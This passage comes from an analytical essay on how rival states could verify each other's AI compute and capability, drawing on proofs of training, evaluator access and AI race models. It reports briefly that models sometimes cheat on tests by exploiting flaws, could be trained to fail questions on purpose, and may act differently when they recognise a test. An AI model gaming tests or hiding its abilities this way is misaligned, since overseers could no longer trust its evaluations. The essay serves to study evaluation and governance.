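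*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reduced the multiple to between 41 and 50, and proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. To get an exact proof, Solberg replaced the model with a whole-number version, whose top-ranked next token matches the original's 86 per cent of the time. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. Solberg describes an Anthropic system, FlashProve, that hides the weights. It handles a model with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion, at roughly 111 tokens a second on one H100, but by default each proof checks only one token of the model's output.

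Proofs of training are further behind. For small networks, *zkDL* (2023) proved each update to a 10-million-parameter model in under a second, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that another system took 16.7 seconds to prove 1.5 seconds of computation. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that proving a fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds but doesn't give the model's size, so the two results are hard to compare. Both methods train a small add-on and leave the rest of the model fixed. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues consider that proving full training would take too much computation to be practical for language models.

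If proving takes 1,000 times as much computation as training, proving a whole 90-day run on the same chips would take nearly 250 years. The prover could instead commit to every step and prove a random sample. If the run had a million steps, proving 300 of them would take about 30 per cent as much computation as the run. If 1 per cent of the steps were false, the sample would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Repeating the same 300 steps would take 0.03 per cent as much computation as the run. Rivals that can agree on a secure room for repeating calculations therefore have little reason to use zero-knowledge proofs of training while proving takes so much computation.

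Commitments alone take almost no computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to all the intermediate values of an inference run and later reveals only a few of them. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. But each check reveals some of the model's weights and can miss cheating in parts of the computation it doesn't cover.

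Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving how well the finished model performs. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test, and the trainer proves the score. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token test, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. A rival would get direct evidence of capability, but only for the model the trainer chose to commit. A state could submit last year's model and keep its best one hidden. A flawless proof of one training run has the same gap, since it cannot rule out a second run on other chips.

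### The verifier's dilemma

All of these methods rely on someone to do the checking, and Zhao and colleagues explain why paid checkers may not bother. If the checks work, nobody cheats, so a checker can save money by reporting "success" without looking. Once the checkers stop looking, there is an incentive to cheat again.

If a check costs $10,000 and an inspector earns $1 million for each false record it finds, checking pays only if more than 1 per cent of the records are false. A larger reward lowers that figure but never brings it to zero. Zhao and colleagues prove that no reward scheme has an equilibrium in which both sides are always honest if honest records always pass, checking costs something and the only possible reports are "success" and "fail". They also cite studies that found verifiers on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, often had an incentive to skip their checks.

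One remedy is to plant errors in the records. If 2 per cent of the records contain one and the inspector earns $1 million for each one it finds, checking a record earns it $20,000 on average and is worth doing even when nobody cheats. In an AI agreement, the prover would have to give a neutral party a sealed list of the planted errors beforehand. Otherwise, it could pass off real cheating as a test.

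The dilemma is weaker for a government that checks its own rival. If a missed violation would cost it $100 billion and a reliable audit costs $1 million, the audit is worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation is above one in 100,000. Contractors and neutral inspectors do not bear that loss, so they need planted errors to keep them checking.

Planted errors do not help against a verifier that lies. Zhao and colleagues propose paying several verifiers according to how well their reports agree, but a government that wanted an excuse to leave an agreement would not care about the fee. The signed log is more useful because a prover facing a false accusation can show the disputed record to a third party, and the fingerprint will confirm that it is the same record the accuser signed for.

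## From chips to capability: estimating how close a rival is

Even if every check described so far works and the United States knows to within a few per cent how much computation China has used for training, it still does not know how good China's models are. Chip counts and training records measure only one of the things that make a model capable, so a verifier has to estimate the others. Fudenberg and Koh's basic model and Tan's account of a final rush do not address this problem, because both assume that a side can learn its rival's position.

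### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Researchers describe this improvement as a yearly multiplier. At 3x, a training run achieves as much as a run three times its size would have achieved a year earlier. A verifier can use the multiplier to convert a run into effective compute, the amount of computation that would have given the same result with the algorithms of some starting date:

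*E* = *C* × *a*<sup>*t*</sup>

Here *C* is the run's actual FLOP, *a* is the yearly multiplier and *t* is the number of years since the starting date.

Researchers disagree widely about *a*. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) puts it at about 3x. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated about 6x, with a range from 1x (no gain) to 50x. That same month, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated 16x to 60x for "catch-up" progress, meaning the yearly fall in the computation needed to match an existing capability.

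Take a rival with 100,000 H100s, which can carry out a run of about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days. If it later repeats the run on the same chips with newer algorithms, analysts who agree about the chips could still reach very different estimates of its effective compute:

| Yearly multiplier | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
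| 6x | 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| 16x | 4.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 7.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| 60x | 1.8 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>30</sup> |

The highest estimate is 20 times the lowest after one year and 400 times the lowest after two. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, a factor of 20 equals about 26 months of growth, so a 20 per cent error in the chip count matters little by comparison.

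Part of this gap comes from measuring different things. A developer at the frontier has to discover what works, while a follower already knows that the goal is achievable and can often read how others reached it. The catch-up figures therefore suit a rival that is behind. If such a rival can use only a hundredth of the computation that the leader used for its best model, it would match that model in about 4.2 years at 3x a year, but in less than 14 months at 60x. A government that relaxes because its rival has few chips may be relying on the slower rate when the faster one applies.

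Newer evidence from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggests that progress from sources other than training compute has sped up (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

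A rough calculation, not METR's own, shows what this could mean for the multiplier. Training compute that doubles every six months grows 4x a year. With algorithms improving at 3x a year, effective compute would have grown 12x a year before the change. If the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, a pace 1.9 times as fast means growth of 12<sup>1.9</sup>, or about 112x a year. Training compute still accounts for 4x of that, which leaves 28x for everything else, including better data and longer thinking at test time. METR's interval would put the figure between about 10x and 260x.

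Even that range may be too narrow. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when it includes other companies' models. At 1.1x, the multiplier would be slightly below 4x, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate.

### Copying, thinking time and automated research

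A follower can also train its model on the answers of a leader's model, a technique called distillation. Much of the capability it gains this way comes from the leader's training, so an estimate based on the follower's own training records would be too low. A state that steals a finished model's weights needs no training compute, only enough chips to run the model. Scher and Thiergart list protecting weights against theft among the work that must start early.

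Developers can get more from an existing model by using more computation on each problem. If a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 20, and a computer can check the answers, 60 independent attempts have a 95 per cent chance of producing a solution. The extra attempts change neither the model nor its training record. A rival with many chips serving customers could therefore become more capable in an emergency by reassigning those chips to its own researchers.

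AI systems that help with research make it harder to estimate how close a rival is, because its rate of progress may change while its chip count stays the same. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips for experiments. He argues that counting those chips brings AI's share below half.

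Tadepalli uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

*L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *K*<sup>0.45</sup>

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *K* is the compute available for experiments. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46 per cent, and doubling both doubles it. To double progress without more experimental compute, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour.

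This dispute affects how much a verifier can infer from chips. Experiments run on chips, so workload records could reveal a large increase in *K*. AI labour runs on chips too, but the records would not show how much useful research each chip-hour produced. If Tadepalli is right, compute monitoring gives more warning of a rival's acceleration than METR's figure suggests. He concludes that his result favours rules that restrict research compute.

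OpenAI's account of its progress is closer to Tadepalli's view. The company attributes its steep gains in 2026 mainly to long-term research and compute investment, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Outsiders have no way to check how much each contributed.

### A common score for prediction

A verifier could avoid much of this guesswork if developers published a comparable measure of their models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's internal scores on 22 November. He acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures more urgent.

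To calculate the score, a developer gives the model a text and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens, log-perplexity is

−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) / *N*

On OpenAI's main test set, where lower scores are better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40 per cent. A later model at 0.76, which would correspond to 47 per cent, began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems.

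Log-perplexity scores would have misled a rival about OpenAI's progress for almost three years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Log-perplexity measures pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason before they answer. Pachocki concedes that the measure has this weakness. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, according to the limitations listed in Mint's *Explained*.

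Comparing companies is harder than following one company over time, because developers train on different data and split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a page into 250 tokens with an average error of 0.9 per token, while another divides it into 200 with an average error of 1.1. The total error is 225 for the first model and 220 for the second, so the second predicts the page better despite its worse score per token. Scoring per character would correct for the difference in tokens, but it would not stop a developer from training heavily on material that resembles the test. Microsoft's AI chief has also objected that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

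Even a perfect comparison would not show what a model with a given score can do. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear between scores of 0.70 and 0.68, but he says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A rival that learned OpenAI's exact score would know no more than OpenAI does about those capabilities.

### Testing a rival's model

Rivals can also test each other's models directly. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so they would not interfere with the tests. The tests mainly measured bad behaviour, such as flattery or helping with misuse, and gave little evidence about who was ahead. The testers did not yet have access to GPT-5, and both companies had released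 newer models by the time they published the results in August.

Two states would want proof that they were testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: making sure that the correct model takes the test, protecting both sides' secrets, and finding a test that works. For the first two, they suggest a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that can do the kind of private computation Harack describes. In outline, a test could work like this:

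1. The developer gives the verifier a fingerprint of the model's weights.
2. The developer loads the weights into the sealed environment, and the verifier loads the questions.
3. The program checks that the weights match the fingerprint, runs the test and releases a signed score.
4. The chips that serve the model to users produce a fingerprint of the weights they hold. If it matches, the tested model is the one in use.

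The fingerprint must also cover the software around the model, since the same weights may perform much better with tools or more computing time per task. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of these methods soon, though their doubts about the security of existing chips apply here too.

The last step does not help with a model a state has never deployed. Workload records could fill part of this gap. If they account for nearly all of the declared chips' time, the verifier can list every large training run and demand a test of each resulting model. This would still miss a stolen model or one trained at a hidden site.

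The third difficulty Scher and Thiergart describe is the hardest to solve through engineering, because the science of evaluation is young. Baker and colleagues add that even a securely verified score needs separate analysis to determine whether it addresses the concern behind the rule. For example, a model may score below an agreed limit on a biology test and still help someone make a weapon in a way the test does not cover.

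### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An evaluator who works inside a laboratory can examine unreleased models and ask the staff about them. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman soon promised "employee level" access at OpenAI. By the end of November both companies had named evaluators, but neither had shown that it would grant that much access.

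Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of consulting firm Accenture. In October the company was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess.

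OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a defined task:

| Organisation | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring |
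| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

None of these tasks is meant to measure how far OpenAI has got, though the assessors may learn a good deal about it. Apollo is sending six people for four months, so their work will probably continue until at least March 2027. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the two reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of organisations but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

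NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a similar judgement about the access from Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

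The best example of what inside access can reveal is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which began before the September pledges and is separate from them. Over 11 weeks, METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It learned of three internal models that had finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic's pace had not changed apart from a single jump. The internal models made that argument much harder to defend.

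Access also let METR judge Anthropic's public statements. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but a rival reading it might have assumed a much smaller speed-up.

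Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but feared giving others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is stronger between states. The evidence that would best convince China that an American estimate is right may also help China catch up, so China might receive only the conclusion of evaluators it has no reason to trust.

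Rules that protect trade secrets can also prevent evaluators from comparing laboratories. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion in October would bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would reduce leaks, but no single team could watch both laboratories and judge how far one is ahead of the other.

### Why a test can give the wrong answer

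METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026 METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored cheating, and METR said the estimates were not robust. A model cheats when it passes by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Counting such runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may hide an ability to do the task without cheating.

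The two ends of that range differ by a factor of about 25, or about 18 months of progress if time horizons doubled every four months. A government using the same test results could conclude that its rival was level with it or a year and a half ahead, even though the evaluators in this case had the developer's cooperation.

Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. A tester may give it poor instructions or too little time. A developer can also train it to fail particular questions, which a state would have a motive to do under an agreement that capped capability. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and Pachocki expects them to get better at recognising tests. A failed task is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, although a genuine success is strong evidence that it has one.

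Evaluation results also may not carry over to other settings, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, points out in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, adds that results vary more as testers move from a single model to a complete system and then to groups of AI agents. A rival would deploy those larger systems.

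### How much a rival can know

Together, these methods would give a verifier a detailed picture of a rival's chips and a much vaguer one of its capability:

| Fact about the rival | How well agreed monitoring could show it | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of declared chips | Well | Losses too small for a sample to catch |
| Size of training runs on declared chips | Well, once the checks can resist a state | Work that left no record |
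| Undeclared computing capacity | Roughly | Small sites, smuggled chips and rented chips |
| Capability of released models | Roughly | Cheating, weak tests and differences in tools |
| Capability of unreleased models | Roughly with inside access, hardly at all without it | Redactions, hidden models and deliberate failure |
| Efficiency of its algorithms | Hardly at all | Estimates that differ 20-fold after one year |
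| When it will be ready to deploy | Hardly at all | Sudden new abilities and leaders' decisions |

A mature verification scheme might come close to providing perfect information about large training runs on declared chips, but "near-perfect information" overstates what monitoring could provide overall. A rival's capability would remain largely private, with outside estimates off by a year or more of progress. Some of that uncertainty would persist even if the rival were completely open, because developers do not fully know what their own models can do. A realistic model of the race would give each side a rough estimate of the other's position and some idea of how wrong that estimate might be.

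## What happens when both sides learn where they stand

Tan predicts that perfect monitoring, which would show each side exactly how close the other was to deploying, would have two effects. A leader that sees its rival is far behind no longer has to fear being beaten, so it can wait until its system is worth deploying on its own merits. Near the end of the race, though, a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first, because it expects to lose everything if it waits. The laggard would not have started this endgame sprint without the monitoring.

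### When monitoring cancels a rush and when it starts one

Both effects appear in the earlier example, where a working system is worth 60, deployment costs 10, the system has an even chance of being safe, and each side loses 100 if it fails. A developer gains by rushing if it thinks the probability that its rival is about to deploy, *q*, is above 0.6. With perfect monitoring, the developer knows whether its rival is about to deploy, so it rushes if the rival is and waits if not.

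Without monitoring, a developer that starts with *q* = 0.7 always rushes. If its guess is right on average, monitoring reduces this to 70 per cent of cases. A developer that starts with *q* = 0.5 never rushes without monitoring, but rushes in 50 per cent of cases with it.

The second developer's extra rushing makes a disaster more likely only because it brings deployment forward. In those cases its rival was going to deploy anyway, and if the two systems are equally unsafe, it hardly matters to everyone else which of them fails. In Tan's formula, the chance that a system is safe after *t* months of research is π = 1 − e<sup>−0.1*t*</sup>. If the rival plans to deploy in month 7, the chance of a disaster is about 50 per cent. If the developer deploys first, in month 5, the chance is 61 per cent.

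Deploying in month 5 is still slightly better for the developer, which expects to lose 47 if it does and 50 if its rival deploys first. It would much prefer to deploy the day before its rival, when its system would be almost as safe as the rival's. But a rival that can also see what is coming may deploy sooner, and a developer that fears this will leave more than a day's margin. With the rival's date fixed at month 7, the developer would deploy no earlier than about month 4.7.

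The table assumes that a sprint moves deployment to month 5, and that without monitoring, a developer that rushes does so just before month 7.

| First guess, *q* | Chance of disaster without monitoring | Chance of disaster with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 55% |

With these numbers, monitoring reduces the danger only if the developer's first guess, which reflects how worried it was beforehand, lies between 0.6 and about 0.82. At 0.7, monitoring prevents enough needless rushes to outweigh the earlier deployment in the remaining cases, but at 0.9 there are too few needless rushes to prevent.

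### Who knows what

The example takes the developer's first guess as given. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead work out what two states would do if each reasoned about the other. Their model has these parts:

- Capability, *x*, is a state's research strength. It is fixed at the start and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ.
- Safety, *s*, is the state's own choice, between 0 and 1. It is the probability that the state's technology causes no disaster if the state wins.
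- Performance, *k*, is capability minus safety, because work on safety slows a state down.
- Enmity, η, measures how much a state minds losing. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to both sides, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − η.
- Decisiveness, *m*, measures how much a lead in performance matters compared with luck.

State 1 wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*m*(*k*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>)

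and its expected payoff is

*s*<sub>1</sub>*P* + (1 − η)*s*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *P*)

When *m* is 0, each side has an equal chance of winning the race. A side with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 57 per cent of the time when *m* is 3, 65 per cent when it is 6 and 88 per cent when it is 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model three times, changing only what the states know. With no information, neither state knows even its own capability, so both choose the same level of safety:

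*s* = μ / (2η[*F*(μ) − *F*(0)])

Here *F*(*x*) is the chance that a state of capability *x* beats a randomly drawn rival that takes equal care. If the formula gives more than 1, the states choose full safety.

With private information, each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. Its choice, again limited to 1, is

*s*(*x*) = ∫ *F*(*c*)<sup>η</sup> d*c* / *F*(*x*)<sup>η</sup>

where the integral covers every *c* up to *x*. Stronger states choose more safety because they can give up some performance and still expect to win. Weak states take the biggest risks.

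With public information, each state knows both capabilities, and its choice of safety depends on the gap between them. There is no short general formula, but when two states know they are level, each chooses a safety level of *s* = 2/(η*m*), up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, they choose full safety when *m* is 2, but only 0.37 when it is 6 and 0.11 when it is 20, which makes a disaster 89 per cent likely. Neither state gains an advantage from cutting safety, because both cut it equally.

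A wide gap has the opposite effect. The leader can afford to be careful, and the laggard gains little by being reckless. Whether public information makes the race safer on average depends on which effect is larger, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this depends on decisiveness. With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Their article plots the risks as curves. Solving the equations numerically gives roughly these chances of disaster:

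| Decisiveness, *m* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 28% | 18% |
| 6 | 5% | 43% | 44% |
| 20 | 16% | 49% | 55% |

The switch comes only at *m* = 6, where a state that abandoned safety would beat an equally capable and fully careful rival 99.8 per cent of the time. Below that point, luck matters enough that two states that know they are close gain too little from cutting corners, so they show restraint. Private information is worse there because a weak state that does not know whether its rival is just as weak gambles in case it is behind.

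The column in which nobody knows anything is the safest, but it has little practical use because developers always know a good deal about their own systems. The choice about monitoring is therefore between the other two columns.

The atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Secrecy had replaced publication, and the work was heavily funded. If AI follows the same course, monitoring would help most in the early years and could do harm near the end, as Tan predicts. The model does not show this directly, because *m* stays fixed throughout each race. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave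 a version with a changing *m* to later work.

AI developers cannot yet forecast their own progress as well as the designers of the atomic bomb could in 1942. This suggests that luck plays a large part in the race, which favours openness for now.

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing AI developer may run dangerous systems too. Emery-Xu and colleagues add a version in which both states' safety counts. Each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but receives only part of the benefit, so both take less care, whatever they know about each other. If both states' safety counts equally, the chance of disaster with no information at *m* = 6 rises from 5 to 48 per cent.

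### Why an earlier model found that information is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had reached the bleaker conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016) that the danger grows as rival teams learn more about each other. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each is tempted to skimp on safety to finish first. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can also make a disaster more likely.

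The results differ because Armstrong and his colleagues assume that the team with the highest performance always wins. The later model matches this assumption when *m* grows without limit and luck disappears. In that case, a state with private information chooses safety of *x*/(1 + η). With public information, the leader chooses safety equal to the capability gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1.

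A state in the middle of the range, with *x* = 0.72 and η = 0.9, chooses safety of 0.38 if it cannot see its rival. If it sees that it leads by 0.09, it cuts safety to 0.1, because any more would let its rival win. If it sees that it leads by 0.72, it raises safety to 0.8. In a race without luck, knowing about a small lead is therefore very dangerous.

Even without luck, information does not always make matters worse. At μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9 the two average risks are almost identical, at about 49 per cent. Public information is the more dangerous of the two only if capabilities can vary more widely than that, which makes weak winners rarer under private information. (The condition printed in the article would put the threshold for μ at 2.84. That appears to be a misprint, since the article's own limiting formulas give about 1.44.)

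In an informal summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and still invested in safety, contrary to the older model's prediction. This is weak evidence, because a laboratory can publish some results and hide others, and the laboratories have since become more secretive. The three also warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

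### Laggards that give up and laggards that gamble

Economists who studied patent races in the 1980s found that rivals who can see each other's progress may stop racing. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole showed that a firm that is only slightly behind may drop out if it knows the leader will see and match any attempt to catch up, but stays in if it can overtake the leader before the leader reacts. Harris and Vickers (1985) similarly found that once one firm has a large enough advantage, the other gives up and the leader can proceed at its own pace.

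The best case for openness is that a visible lead would end the race, and the leader could spend the time it gained on safety. But a firm that abandons a patent race loses only the patent and can invest in something else, while a state that expects its rival to gain military dominance may think it has no alternative. It may also be able to deploy what it already has, an option that the patent models leave out.

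*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), includes that option. In its model, two states can always see each other's technical knowledge, which grows by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster is worth −1 to both states, victory 0, and defeat −*e*, where *e* is the enmity between them.

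Suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 per cent chance of losing anyway. Deploying is worth −0.2 − 0.5*e*, where *e* is enmity, and waiting is worth −*e*, so deploying is better when enmity exceeds 0.4. If the chance of winning is only 5 per cent and the risk of disaster is unchanged, enmity must exceed 0.8, and if the laggard has no chance of winning, it has no reason to gamble.

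The most dangerous laggard is therefore one that is clearly behind but still able to win. Stafford and his colleagues compare it to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner of the track. Runners far behind accept defeat, and runners who are level can hope to win fairly. If the laggard catches up, it may become more careful, because it can build an equally powerful system more safely. In their model, a level race is safer than an uneven one when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to win. Otherwise, a level race is usually more dangerous.

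This complicates Tan's account, in which the danger comes when a laggard sees that its rival is close to deploying. Whether the laggard rushes to deploy also depends on how good its own system is. Monitoring could lead a state that is a year behind to rush, but have no such effect on one that is five years behind or level with its rival.

Monitoring may also narrow the gap it measures. Stafford and his colleagues warn that greater openness could turn a hopeless laggard into a capable one by revealing how the leader's technology works. This is another reason to use checks that disclose only a result, such as a test score, and keep the method secret.

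In the model, sharing safety methods can also increase the overall danger, because states may deploy systems they would otherwise hold back. With enmity at 0.3, both states hold back their most powerful version if it would cause a disaster more than about 20 per cent of the time. If safety research reduces that risk to below 17 per cent, both deploy it at every stage. Further improvements then make the race safer again.

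### Sputnik and the missile gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War races. They use the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, as an example of rivals learning that they are close. Before October 1957, President Eisenhower had given little priority to speed in the American satellite programme. The Soviet launch showed that he had underestimated his rival, and the United States hurried. An American launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January. The haste fits the idea of a sprint, although a failed satellite launch endangered few people.

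The "missile gap" is an example of a wide lead that went unseen. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States believed it was behind and rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four.

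Satellite photographs did much to correct the error. An American spy satellite first returned usable film in August 1960, and by September 1961 US intelligence had sharply reduced its estimate of the Soviet force. The Soviet government had not agreed to this monitoring and could do little to stop it.

By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, over 95 per cent of them built after it learned in 1961 that it was ahead of the Soviet Union. This counts against the idea that a leader relaxes when it sees that its rival is weak. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented the build-up by revealing its true strength at the start. That is possible, since programmes begun in fear can be hard to stop. But learning that it was ahead did not stop the United States from building missiles, just as learning that Germany had no bomb did not stop the Manhattan Project.

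Soviet behaviour fits the theory of the frustrated laggard better. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States had far stronger nuclear forces than the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev realized that his bluff had failed. The following year he secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and historians commonly think he did so partly to make up for Soviet weakness. The resulting crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

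The comparison with AI is limited because the models assume a single prize, whereas a missile force grows one missile at a time and having 40 does not settle the contest. A leader in AI that learned it was ahead by forty to four might have more reason to pause, because continuing to race would risk a disaster for a victory that was already likely. It might equally try to make its lead permanent, as the United States did.

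### Sharing the prize

Tan proposes to counter the sprint by making losing less terrible. He would combine verification with a windfall clause, an agreement that the winner will share the gains from its AI system with the loser. In his formulas, *S* is the loser's share, which the example has so far set to zero.

If the system is worth 60, leading and following are equally attractive when *S* is one third. The leader then expects (2/3) × 30 − 50 − 10 = −40, and the follower expects (1/3) × 30 − 50 = −40. Above one third, each side would rather follow than lead, so neither has a reason to deploy first. This threshold moves closer to one half as the system becomes more valuable.

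Tan also calculates the share that would delay deployment until it benefits the two sides jointly:

*S* = (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)

In the example, this is 50/110, or about 45 per cent. He favours setting the share a little too high, because a needless delay loses some benefits for a time, while a premature deployment could be catastrophic.

A share smaller than a third helps prevent rushing if the sides are unsure about each other. With *S* at 10 per cent, the developer rushes only if *q* exceeds about 0.7, and with *S* at 20 per cent, only if it exceeds 0.82. But if monitoring shows for certain that the rival is about to deploy, *S* must be at least a third to stop the developer from rushing. Better monitoring near the end of a race therefore requires a more generous agreement.

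Prize-sharing works badly between sides that distrust each other's safety work. If a developer gives its own system a 0.5 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.3, the loser's share would have to exceed 83 per cent before the developer preferred to follow. The developer then mainly fears the rival's mistakes, and sharing the prize does little to reduce that risk. The winner may also be unable to share the part of the prize that matters most to states, and a third of the profits would do little to reassure a country that feared military domination.

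The loser must also believe that the winner will keep its promise. Suppose both sides promise half. A developer that would keep its own promise expects −45 from leading, and prefers to follow if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will keep its promise too. But a developer that intends to break its promise expects −30 from leading and −35 from following even a perfectly honest rival, so it will sprint however much it trusts the other side. The agreement therefore has to hold each side to its own promise as well as reassure it about its rival.

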